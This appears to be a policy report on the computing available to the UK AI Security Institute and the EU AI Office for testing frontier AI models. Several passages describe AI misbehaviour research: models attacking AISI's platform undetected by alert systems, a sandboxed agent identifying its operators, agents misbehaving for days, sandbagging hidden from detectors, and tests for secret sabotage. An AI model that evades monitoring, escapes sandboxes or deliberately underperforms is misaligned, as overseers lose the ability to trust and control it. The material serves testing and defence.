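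The reason for the episode is less clear. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to comparable US organisations, and that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism. TNW, in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, said it hadn't verified the FT's report. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them. ITPro linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September.

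Politico relied on two anonymous sources, one a senior US official. An unnamed British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. That makes it fairly likely that the request was made, but no minister confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. The US official also said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, it is odd that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, unless US testers had finished first.

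The account of how the dispute ended also relies partly on press reports. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan's speech the next day fits that account. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he described weeks of work with the US government and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He didn't say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Outsiders may never find out, because the government said in a January 2026 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that it gives no "running commentary" on which models are being tested.

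By December AISI was clearly working closely with OpenAI again. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, without their usual safeguards, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved in just over five hours. In this case, the scarce resource Britain contributed seems to have been a good test rather than accelerators.

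### Would more British computing have helped?

If AISI had had all of Isambard-AI to itself in September, it could have run about 340 copies of a trillion-parameter model, at sixteen accelerators a copy. But it would still have had no copy of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic wasn't selling access outside the United States. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic would have needed an invitation, and Anthropic would have had to upload the weights before anyone could test the model on a protected joint machine.

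Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were slightly different, because AISI could have bought ordinary access to them after launch if the companies sold them in Britain. Without the companies' permission, it would still have missed the chance to test them before release, and probably the chance to test the versions without safeguards.

A bigger computer could conceivably help a government bargain with a developer that wanted to use it. But the developer would want it for training models or serving customers, which take far more computing than testing. Nothing in the reports suggests that computing played a part in the October agreement.

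### What a government can still do with its own machines

This is a strong objection to buying accelerators in the hope of testing Claude or GPT on them, but a much weaker one to owning a moderate number for other work.

**Open-weight models** are the clearest case. Once an evaluator has downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor a foreign government can take them back. Even the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs only sixteen accelerators. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed-weight ones by some months, so if AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed-weight model, it can watch for the first open-weight model with the same ability. Once that model is released, no company will be able to switch the ability off for everyone.

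The case for **research on methods** is nearly as good. Charnock and colleagues say that white-box methods have proved most useful on open-weight models, where outsiders can already use them. Researchers can use these models to practise finding hidden abilities, including those a model conceals by deliberately doing badly on a test. If a developer later offers Level 3 access for a few weeks, the researchers won't have to spend that time building tools. A method that works on an open-weight model may still fail on a larger closed-weight one.

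**Repeat tests after release** are a weaker reason for a government to have its own computers when the model is closed-weight. An evaluator can store an open-weight model and run the same file again two years later. The developer of a closed-weight model can update or withdraw it, and a government supercomputer, such as the one in Bristol, can't prevent that. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication needs stable access to the same version, even after newer ones replace it. For closed-weight models, that requires an agreement with the developer and money for tokens.

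**Independence** is the most appealing reason and the hardest to assess. If access to a model stops, a team with its own accelerators can't test that model, but it can continue working with open-weight models and keep its staff and skills. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, has called for stand-alone British infrastructure in key areas. But she also warned that the UK's scientific strength "may not be sufficient" to secure reliable access to some technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. When Narayan announced the restored access, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

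Governments can also become dependent on developers' donations. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes a new British organisation with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely as computing and model credits. This seems reasonable for a lab that will work on detecting diseases and developing treatments, but it would be a bad arrangement for AISI, because the companies under test would be paying for much of the testing and could stop. A government should pay for its own tokens even when it doesn't need its own accelerators for a test.

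## What computing does the UK AI Security Institute have?

AISI can afford to buy its own tokens. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year on its website. The 100-billion-token test described earlier cost about $92,500 (£69,000), so a hundred such tests would cost about a tenth of a year's funding. For accelerators, AISI is entitled to use national supercomputers, which it shares with thousands of other researchers, and it also rents computing from Amazon.

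### How a promise became £1.5 billion

In April 2023 ministers announced a Frontier AI Taskforce, which received an initial £100 million, and in November they turned it into the permanent institute. In the founding document, the government promised the institute "priority access" to the AIRR supercomputers. It also promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

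The AIRR was still mostly a plan. Conference slides from 2023 on the website of STFC, a public research council, put the whole AIRR at over £300 million, with Isambard-AI as its main part. AISI now says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it covers the UK's exascale programme as well as the AIRR. An exascale computer can do at least a billion billion high-precision calculations a second. The UK plans to put its machine in Edinburgh, and AISI will get no computing from it until it opens.

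The £1.5 billion is the value of the shared programmes, not money AISI can spend, and equals about 23 years of the institute's funding. Even Isambard-AI alone would strain AISI's budget. It costs over £300 million across five to six years, or at least £50 million to £60 million a year, which is most of what AISI receives.

The figures on the website may also be slightly old. The page names Adam Beaumont as interim director, though Henry de Zoete had the job by autumn 2026. It also links to a report that AISI first published in December 2025, so the text was probably written between those dates.

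### The machines behind the claim

Isambard-AI is much larger than Dawn, the other AIRR machine described so far, with 5,448 accelerators to Dawn's 1,000 or so. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give its speed as over 21 exaflops, or 21 billion billion calculations a second, on less than 5 megawatts of power. That figure is for 8-bit numbers, which are precise enough for a lot of AI work. At 64-bit precision, which many scientific simulations need and which people normally use to judge exascale machines, Isambard-AI reaches about a quarter of an exaflop. An evaluator running a language model can mostly ignore the 64-bit figure, and memory often matters more than either speed.

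The machine's builders expected the first phase by the middle of 2024 and the rest by the end of that year, but the full machine didn't open until July 2025. For its first 20 months, AISI therefore had priority on a national resource that was still largely under construction. The first phase had 168 accelerators, just enough to fully retrain the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example if nobody else was using them.

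Many people want to use them. The draft programme for the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* lists talks on Nightingale-AI, a large project to build open medical models, and on a language model that works in Welsh. It also lists a talk by BeyondMath, a start-up, on physics models that it first developed for Formula 1 cars. Projects like these have to wait when AISI uses its priority on a busy day.

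The AIRR is also growing. The programme mentions new "AI Data Facilities" at Bristol and at EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. HPE, which built Isambard-AI, was to present a way to isolate the network traffic of different groups running containers on the machine. This could help with the weak separation between users that made the 2024 design unsuitable for the most dangerous models.

It's less clear whether AISI uses Dawn. None of the AISI talks in the programme mentions it, but the conference was about Isambard, so this is very weak evidence that AISI doesn't use it. Adapting software to Dawn's Intel accelerators takes work, and an institute with good access to Isambard-AI may have little reason to do it.

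### What does priority mean?

Neither the founding document nor AISI's website attaches a number of hours or a share of any machine to the word "priority". It could refer to several quite different arrangements:

- a fixed share of the accelerators, which sit idle when AISI doesn't need them
- a higher place in the queue, so that AISI's jobs start first when other jobs finish
- the right to interrupt other people's jobs
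- a shorter application process, with no special treatment afterwards

For much of AISI's work, a higher place in the queue would be almost as good as a fixed share. Running the trillion-parameter model takes sixteen accelerators, or four of Isambard-AI's 1,362 nodes, and with that many nodes, a few probably become free every hour. The full retraining example needs 42 nodes. If jobs were limited to one day, AISI would wait at most a day for enough jobs to finish. A shorter application process would help much less in the week that a new model comes out.

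Each 1% of Isambard-AI provides about 477,000 accelerator-hours a year, equal to 54 accelerators running continuously. Renting that much computing at $2.74 per accelerator-hour would cost $1.3 million, or roughly £1 million. If AISI had a tenth of the machine, it would get about £10 million of computing a year on top of its £66 million, assuming nobody charges it for the time.

Ordinary users can already get substantial time on Isambard-AI. Besides the research awards described earlier, small companies can apply for up to 20,000 hours through a rapid scheme, according to the University of Bristol. The largest award, a million hours, is about 2% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity and enough for 86 month-long runs of the sixteen-accelerator example. AISI's priority may therefore matter more for getting machines quickly than for total hours, unless it trains many large models.

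### The research platform on Amazon's cloud

Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) do their daily work on the AISI Research Platform, an Amazon-based system described in the institute's July 2026 post on finding misconfigurations. AISI staff also call it "AWS-based" in the summary of a talk for the Isambard conference, so there is little doubt that the institute relies on commercial cloud.

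A job advertisement from AISI (2026), dated 26 May, suggests that the institute expects the same engineers to work with clouds and supercomputers. The chemical and biological team wanted a senior engineer with experience of AWS, Kubernetes and Slurm, or similar tools. Those tools cover both the Amazon platform and Isambard-AI. The advertisement is fairly weak evidence by itself, because employers often list tools they use only a little.

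In the misconfiguration exercise, AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used several frontier models over two weeks to attack a separate staging copy of the platform, which had the same defences but held no real data. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and wanted to reach other researchers' data or steal their credentials. This is a sensible assumption for an AI evaluator, because an agent that escaped from a sandbox on a researcher's machine might start with similar access.

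The teams tried three methods:

- **Reading the source code.** A coding agent reviewed the platform's code and produced the largest number of "high" and "critical" warnings. Many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. This method was the easiest to set up, but it ended up taking the most human time because experienced engineers had to sort through the results.
- **An autonomous attack.** AISI used Inspect to set a model loose in the staging copy, with the task of reading something that a researcher shouldn't be able to read.
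- **An attack with a human in charge.** A security researcher worked with a coding agent, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand.

Both kinds of attack exposed a serious flaw in how the platform kept users apart. An attacker could chain five steps to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. One model found the route using less than £150 in tokens, and the entire project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw.

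AISI fixed the flaw, which was in its own settings rather than in Amazon's systems. The exercise also tested whether anyone would notice an attack. A basic commercial alert system missed all of the autonomous agent's activity, and a more advanced one detected some of it, such as repeated attempts to take over credentials. The staging copy used the same detection systems as the real platform, so AISI knew by 7 July, when it published the results, that some of its monitoring could miss a hostile agent. The incident in which its agents misbehaved for up to three days began less than three weeks later.

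In an earlier case, which AISI reported in April 2026, it put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on the platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it and who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent can learn such things without breaking out of its sandbox, so AISI would have to remove the clues to prevent this kind of leak, even if it moved the same sandbox to a government building.

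### Reaching Isambard-AI from Amazon

AISI has connected its Amazon platform to Isambard-AI. The conference programme from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing describes automatic setup and three kinds of tunnel, or protected connection, from the platform: for a code editor, for web traffic and for Slurm jobs. It doesn't describe a complete test, but the parts would fit together like this:

1. A researcher signs in to a virtual machine on the Amazon platform.
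2. From there, the researcher sends a Slurm job to Bristol, which loads an open-weight model onto a few nodes.
3. The model server on those nodes accepts requests through the web tunnel.
4. Inspect and the sandboxes run on the Amazon platform and exchange text with the model in Bristol.

This is the split arrangement that seemed most practical earlier. The model runs in Bristol, where its weights and the records of its internal activity can stay, but the prompts, replies and answer keys are all on Amazon's machines at some point. For a weapons test, where the questions and answers are the sensitive part, this isn't much better than renting the accelerators from Amazon as well.

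An attacker who took over a researcher's account through a flaw like the one AISI found might also be able to use that researcher's open connection to Isambard-AI. Bristol's short-lived certificates would limit how long the attacker could use it. AISI could largely avoid both problems by running Inspect and the sandboxes on its own servers, at least for its most sensitive tests.

### The five layers of the Engineering Playbook

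In its June 2026 post on the Engineering Playbook, the AI Security Institute divides the equipment for testing models into five layers. The last column of the table below is an inference from the technical limits in earlier sections.

| Layer | What it provides | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Inspect, which sets tasks, runs tests and scores them | Any ordinary computer |
| Isolate | Sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier tests | Rented or government-owned machines where AISI has administrator rights; difficult on Isambard-AI |
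| Connect | A checkpoint that records calls to model companies and controls spending | Any ordinary server with an outside connection; closed-weight models stay on the companies' side |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing | AWS at present, though government-owned servers could also work |
| Scale | Running and studying the largest open-weight models | Isambard-AI, or a large block of rented accelerators |

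Only the Scale layer needs many accelerators. A government copying AISI could set up the other four layers on ordinary machines and start testing closed-weight models before it had any supercomputer time.

Other organisations already use AISI's software. AISI says it has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandbox tools, and METR has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect. This is good evidence that Evaluate and Isolate don't depend on AISI's machines. There is less evidence for Run and Scale, because AISI is publishing code for only some parts of the playbook and explaining the rest.

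Isolation is probably the hardest layer to get right. In March 2026 AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks that measures whether agents can break out of containers. Evaluators can run these tasks on their own setup before using it to test a more capable model.

### Which published work used Isambard-AI?

AISI staff were due to tell the Isambard conference that the institute had used the machine since its earliest pilots, and that it was "a critical part" of their safety research. According to the summary of their talk, AISI's uses range from daily coding to large training and fine-tuning jobs. The talk was also due to cover AISI papers "powered by Isambard AI", which the summary doesn't name. The most likely candidates are the papers discussed in two other talks by AISI researchers.

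| Work | What it needed | Evidence that it used Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting sandbagging | Deep access to models | Implied by a talk at the conference |
| Alignment pretraining | Training language models from scratch | Implied by a talk at the conference |
| Geodesic Research's midtraining paper | Training language models | Stated in the paper's acknowledgements |
| AISI's alignment case study | Queries to closed-weight models | None |

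**The sandbagging paper** is about models that deliberately do badly on tests. AISI set up a game in which a red team tried to hide this behaviour and a blue team tried to detect it with ten methods. None was reliable, and the better ones needed deeper access to a model than outside evaluators usually get. AISI can get that access to any open-weight model it runs on Isambard-AI, so the machine suits this research.

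The pretraining paper tested whether models behave badly partly because their training text contains so much about AI behaving badly. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about good and bad AI behaviour. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened this effect but didn't eliminate it.

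Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. If each model in a study like this was trained on 500 billion tokens, it would need roughly 2 × 10²² calculations. An accelerator sustaining 400 trillion calculations a second would take around 14,400 hours for one model and 57,500 for four versions. That is almost six times the limit for a first project on Isambard-AI, but only 0.12% of the machine's yearly capacity. Renting that time at $2.74 an hour would cost about $158,000. AISI could have paid for that, so the study's size doesn't prove that it ran on Isambard-AI.

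The evidence is firmer for work by another group. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), from Geodesic Research, thanks AISI for access to Isambard-AI and says the work would not have been possible without it. AISI can therefore get time on the machine for outside researchers as well as for its own staff. The Geodesic team also relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to generate training text and grade results, using credits from the two companies.

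### Is Isambard-AI the institute's main testing machine?

The website AI Tech Connect says AISI's "primary evaluation rig" is Isambard-AI and presents a paper on sabotage as the first published case study. But the paper, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), doesn't mention Isambard-AI or say where the tests were run.

The researchers tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would secretly damage safety research when working as research assistants inside an AI company. All four models are closed-weight. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 wrote the user's messages and made up the results of the commands that the tested model issued. Language models also did the first round of scoring, and people then checked a sample of the suspicious transcripts. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage.

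A test like this needs almost no computing on the evaluator's side. It may not even use a sandbox, because one model simulates the results of another model's commands. Since all the models were closed-weight, none could have run on Isambard-AI. Isambard-AI could have stored or analysed the transcripts, but that work could also be done on a laptop.

The website gets other details wrong. It names the model that ran the scenarios as Sonnet 4.6 instead of Sonnet 4.5. It may have mixed up two studies, since AISI published an update to its sabotage tests on 27 April 2026. It also claims that AISI has a "ring-fenced share" of Isambard-AI, but gives no source, and neither AISI's website nor the Bristol programme mentions such a share.

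The paper shows how much AISI depends on developers for access that more accelerators in Bristol wouldn't have provided. AISI could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first. GPT-5 never did, but Souly and colleagues warn that they had less to read from it. For one comparison, they also had to use the released Opus 4.5 because they no longer had access to the early version.

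AISI's tests of open-weight models would be a much better use of Isambard-AI. In summer 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models, were about as good at hacking as closed-weight models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI also tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, with CAISI. It could have run these models on Isambard-AI, on rented accelerators or through a hosting company, and the results alone don't show which.

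So it's fair to call Isambard-AI an important research machine for AISI. Calling it the main testing machine goes further than the evidence.

### Hours, shares and the most sensitive tests

The most useful figure would be the number of accelerator-hours AISI uses each year, but neither AISI's website nor the conference programme gives it. Publishing a yearly total would reveal very little about individual tests. It would show whether "priority" means 1% of the machine or 20%, and help other governments decide how much computing a body like AISI needs.

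**The split between cloud and supercomputer** would be harder to interpret. A year of hacking tests on closed-weight models could cost millions of pounds in tokens and use no time on Isambard-AI, while the pretraining study might have used 57,500 accelerator-hours at no charge to AISI. Measured by spending, AISI could appear to depend almost entirely on commercial services even if most of its accelerator-hours that year came from public supercomputers.

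AISI's cloud bill might be possible to trace, because the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and British government departments publish their payments above £25,000. But a payment from the department to Amazon could cover many teams, so it wouldn't necessarily show AISI's share. Payments to model companies could be just as hard to separate, particularly if AISI buys access to their models through a cloud provider.

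It is also unclear **where the most sensitive tests run**. Isambard-AI is only for OFFICIAL material, so SECRET material must be kept elsewhere. AISI's posts about its research platform and the playbook don't describe a separate system for classified work. The chemical and biological team's advertisement shows that its engineers need to know AWS, but not that the team keeps weapons rubrics there.

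AISI may not need a large classified computer to test models using secret knowledge. Its experts could use that knowledge to write questions that aren't themselves secret, send them to the model, and move the answers to a classified system for grading. If an expert took ten minutes over each answer, grading 200 would take about 33 hours, less than a working week. The classified system would only need to store the rubric and the grades, which an ordinary office computer could do. If a question would itself reveal a secret, AISI would need an open-weight model and enough accelerators to run it inside a classified facility.

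## What computing does the EU AI Office have?

The AI Office can order a developer to give it access to a model, which AISI can't do. The order can set the speed of the developer's service and cover the machines that run the model, so the law gives the Office a source of computing, though no computers of its own. It is much less clear what other computing the Office has. A 2025 tender includes some cloud support for testing AI agents, and the EU has large public supercomputers that could run open-weight models, but neither the rules on testing nor the tender notice gives the Office any time on those supercomputers.

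### What the Office can demand

The Office's power to test models comes from Article 92 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can test a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act if the information it already has isn't enough. It can also test for "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

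The Commission will therefore often ask a developer for information under Article 91 before testing its model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system. The Commission reportedly made its first such requests on 29 August. A developer that answers fully might never face a test, unless the Office suspects a systemic risk.

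Article 92 mentions access through an API, the kind of online connection that customers' software uses, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of detailed rules that took effect on 10 August, gives a much longer list:

| What the Commission may require | Why it matters for a test |
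|---|---|
| A minimum speed and capacity | The developer has to set aside enough accelerators |
| The weights, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test | Evaluators can do white-box research |
| Access to the infrastructure that hosts the model | Evaluators may be able to check which model they are testing |
| No logging of the Commission's access | The developer keeps no copy of the questions |
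| Any level of access that the developer's employees have | Evaluators could probably use versions without safeguards |

The first row matters most for computing. A developer could grant access but run the model so slowly that a large test became impossible. The Commission can prevent this by setting a minimum speed in its order. For the earlier 100-billion-token test, it could require 165,000 tokens a second for a week. It can also limit the delay before each reply, which adds up when an agent takes hundreds of steps. If each of 770 replies came 30 seconds late, one attempt would take more than six hours longer.

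The developer would have to obtain the accelerators for this work. The regulation doesn't specify who pays for them, which could lead to a dispute with a smaller company.

On paper, the list allows access at least as deep as the deepest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, and deeper than any AISI is known to have received. However, the access must suit the purpose of the test, and the Commission can have logging switched off only as far as is needed to protect the test. A developer can also ask for more time.

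### Confidentiality and the choice of machine

Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain when enforcing it. The July regulation applies the same duties to outside experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have proper security procedures, and it can end the appointment if they stop protecting the developer's secrets.

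Neither Article 92 nor the regulation specifies which computers the Office or its experts should use, and the only machines the regulation mentions are the developer's. The rules still affect the choice, because an expert who received model weights would need to store them securely, and a general-purpose account on a shared supercomputer might not be secure enough.

"Access to model weights" is also ambiguous. It could mean a copy on the Commission's own machine or permission to work with the weights at the developer's site. If the Office has no machine secure enough to hold a copy, only the second is practical, and the developer provides the computing.

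### Models the power may not reach

The AI Act covers models that developers place on the EU market. In September 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so the Office probably couldn't have used Article 92 to get access to it. The Office probably couldn't use Article 92 for a model that a developer uses only inside its own American offices either.

Timing is another weakness. AISI released its findings on an earlier Mythos model six days after the announcement. The Office, by contrast, has to consult the Board, write a reasoned decision and give the developer a deadline, and it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. It could start some of this before a launch, but the procedure seems better suited to a long investigation of a model already on sale.

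The Commission can act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings and with only an initial finding that the developer has broken the rules. This could pressure developers to cooperate before launch, though they might also respond by launching in Europe last.

### A small unit that buys in expertise

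The AI Office's safety unit reportedly has 37 officials. They couldn't build good tests for every serious risk by themselves, so the Commission has hired outsiders.

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice of 2025 divides the work into six lots. The tender is worth €9,080,000, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the tender on 2 May. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), the tender is funded by the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due by 25 August.

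Five lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and harms that arise from how a society uses AI. Their contractors work with the Office to determine how each kind of harm could happen and where to set the thresholds for concern. They also build new tests that only the Commission can use, adapt public tests, and run red-teaming or studies with human participants when the Office asks.

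Lot 6 is the closest the tender comes to buying computing. It covers software for testing AI agents, methods for using that software, and "Cloud infrastructure support". That phrase could mean that the contractor supplies the machines, or only that it helps the Office set up machines the Commission rents separately. Either would be useful for sandboxes and for the program that runs a test. The notice doesn't mention accelerators or a supercomputer.

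Some of the winners have announced their roles:

- **Weapons risks.** FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the consortium for Lot 1. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* also names three subcontractors, one of which, Equistamp, does the engineering for evaluations.
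- **Social harms.** Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, says the Office chose it and its collaborators for the work on sociotechnical risks.

These announcements don't cover the cloud lot, so they don show who supplies the machines, if anyone does. SecureBio (2026) also reports an earlier contract with CAISI, the American testing centre. So the EU and the US are buying biological tests from the same small group of specialists, even if they run the tests on different computers.

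The tender is too small to pay for much computing on top of its other costs. An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million. If Lot 6 received that much and spent a third on tokens, it could pay for about six 100-billion-token tests at the earlier price of $92,500 each. The small budget may matter less for closed-weight models if developers have to cover the cost of access under Article 92.

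### At least one test of its own

The Office had already run tests before the tender closed. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (17 July 2025) describes an exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies. The Office was one of three members that ran the agent tests for the cybersecurity part of the exercise.

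The Office could therefore run agent tests a year before Article 92 applied. It may have used its own accounts, a partner's platform or a contractor's machines. The exercise is decent evidence that the Office has staff who can run a technical test. It doesn't suggest a large computing budget, because an evaluator can run such tests without accelerators on its side.

### The developer's systems

The Office would most likely test closed-weight models on the developer's servers, which are also the source of computing best described in the law. Before Article 92 applied, access depended on negotiation. In May 2026 the Commission was in talks about access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It gave no specifics on safeguards, so it is unclear whether the Office would have used an ordinary account, a private service without logs, or machines at the companies' offices.

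The power to demand access should now make these talks easier for the Commission, but the developer's machines still have to process every question. Under the rule on logging, the Office can require developers to turn logging off, while AISI has to request it. Access to the hosting infrastructure might let the Office's experts check that logging is off. That would take people who know how to inspect a large company's systems, which is a different skill from writing biology questions.

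The developer's systems are a worse choice for testing open-weight models. If the Office wanted to test whether a Chinese model would help users with weapons, it could demand access through the developer's service, but its questions would go to the developer's servers. It would be much safer to download the weights and run them on a machine in Europe, for which the Office would need its own accelerators or access to someone else's.

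### The Commission's cloud contracts

The European Commission's digital services department has bought cloud services that could provide some of the computing for testing frontier AI models. The contracts are worth €180 million and were awarded on 17 June 2026, according to a procurement record (European Commission, 2026). The services must be entirely in the EU, and the Commission can install its own software on the suppliers' machines.

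Four European suppliers won contracts, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión adjudica una licitación de 180 millones de euros*, which reproduces the Commission's announcement. The Commission hired four at once so that it wouldn't depend too much on any of them. It assessed the bidders against eight objectives in its Cloud Sovereignty Framework:

- strategic, legal and operational control
- the environment
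- an open supply chain and open technology
- security
- compliance with EU law

The bidders also had to show that companies from outside the EU had only limited control over their technology and services. This leaves room for some American hardware or software. For example, a European supplier with Nvidia chips would presumably still qualify, since there are few alternatives.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it could plausibly use these contracts, which would suit answer keys, rubrics and sandboxes well. A European supplier would also reduce the risk from American legal demands. It isn't clear whether the AI Office has an account, or whether the contracts include enough accelerators to run a very large model. Price is unlikely to be the obstacle. Even with the surcharge for a French security label, the sixteen-accelerator rental described earlier would cost at most about $44,200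 a month.

### Contractors' machines

Contractors need somewhere to build and try out their tests, and they may already have cloud accounts, sandboxes and credits with model developers. The Office could use these quickly and without a separate purchase. Contractors also have more freedom than a government department to change suppliers or try new software.

The most sensitive material might end up on the least protected machine. The Commission could buy a carefully chosen European cloud for itself while a subcontractor kept the same test questions about weapons on an ordinary American one. The tender calls for tests that are private to the Commission, which will stay private only if everyone who helps write them also protects them.

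The Commission can appoint independent experts under Article 92 from a standing list, from the scientific panel that advises it, or through a procurement procedure. Contractors don't automatically become independent experts. When the Commission judges experts' independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous twelve months, as well as any shared ownership, staff or resources.

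The word "resources" could cause problems for evaluators. Many researchers accept free computing or model credits from the companies they study, as Geodesic Research did from OpenAI and Anthropic. The regulation doesn't mention credits or ban such support, but an expert who relied on it might struggle to appear independent. Public computing would give these experts an alternative, which is a better reason for the Office to fund accelerators than the needs of its own 37 officials.

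### EuroHPC supercomputers and AI factories

EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries share supercomputers, has machines much larger than an evaluator would need. *Compute for Good*, a 2024 report by a Spanish-speaking think tank on global risks, describes eight working supercomputers and two more in preparation. The biggest, JUPITER in Germany, was due to have about 24,000 chips of the type used in Isambard-AI. One per cent of those would be about 240 chips, enough for fifteen copies of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.

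EuroHPC is also setting up AI factories, which combine a supercomputer with data centres, technical services and specialist staff. They are meant for a wide range of public and private users, including start-ups. Bas and Acelas (2024), in *Compute for Good*, set out the main ways to get time on the machines under the rules of the time:

| Route | Share of machine time | Relevance to an evaluator |
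|---|---|---|
| AI and data-intensive work | Up to 20%, on machines with AI accelerators | Open to public bodies as well as companies, but inference could use only 10% of an award |
| Extreme scale | Up to 50%, on the largest machines | For projects far bigger than most tests |
| Regular access | Up to 70%, on all machines | For large projects |
| Benchmark and development access | Up to 5%, on all machines | For small awards |

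The shares are limits for each route, which all its users have to divide between them.

Under these rules, the AI Office could perhaps have applied as a public body, but the limit on inference would have ruled out most of its tests, because testing a finished model is almost entirely inference. To get the 11,520 accelerator-hours in the earlier 30-day example, the Office would have needed an award of 115,200 hours and some other use for the remaining 90%.

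A small application would have allowed little inference. The lowest minimum request was 7,000 node-hours on Vega, a machine in Slovenia with four accelerators per node. That is 28,000 accelerator-hours, of which 2,800 could be used for inference. Sixteen accelerators running continuously would use those 2,800 hours in about a week.

EuroHPC may have changed these rules since 2024, especially as it has shifted towards AI. The figures still show that an evaluator can be eligible to use a public supercomputer while the rules exclude the work it needs to do. They matter less for retraining, which isn't inference and suits these machines much better.

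Using JUPITER would also raise security concerns. It is at Jülich, one of the centres that took machines offline after the break-ins of May 2020. Its Arm processors would cause the same problems with sandboxes as Isambard-AI's.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), dated 28 July, invites groups of organisations to bid to set up still larger sites, called "AI gigafactories". The Office can't use them this year because EuroHPC still has to choose the consortia.

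### A computing fund for the AI Office

Bas and Acelas recommended giving the AI Office a computing budget to use as it saw fit. The Office would use a little of it for its own projects and give most to academics and outside evaluators. It would also hand out credits for developers' online services, because some companies wouldn't agree to put their models on a EuroHPC machine and some researchers don't know how to use one.

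The case for a fund rests partly on a promise that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, made at the UK's AI summit in November 2023. She said that independent scientists who evaluate AI would need public funding and "access to the best supercomputers". A fund would let the Office act on this without making each researcher go through a long application.

Bas and Acelas didn't propose a size for the fund. A million accelerator-hours a year, as much as the largest award on Isambard-AI, would be about 0.5% of JUPITER's capacity, so a useful fund wouldn't take much away from other scientists. But the Office would also need people to choose projects and check them for security risks, and with 37 officials, it might find those people harder to get than the computing.

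The report also raised the more ambitious idea of a secure cluster where researchers could retrain frontier models and study their internal activity. Bas and Acelas thought protecting the weights from capable attackers would probably require a physically isolated building, confidential computing and an experienced security team. The cluster was a reasonable idea in 2024, but it looks less urgent now that the Commission can demand access to models on the developer's own machines. However, a developer would always have more control there than in a public building.

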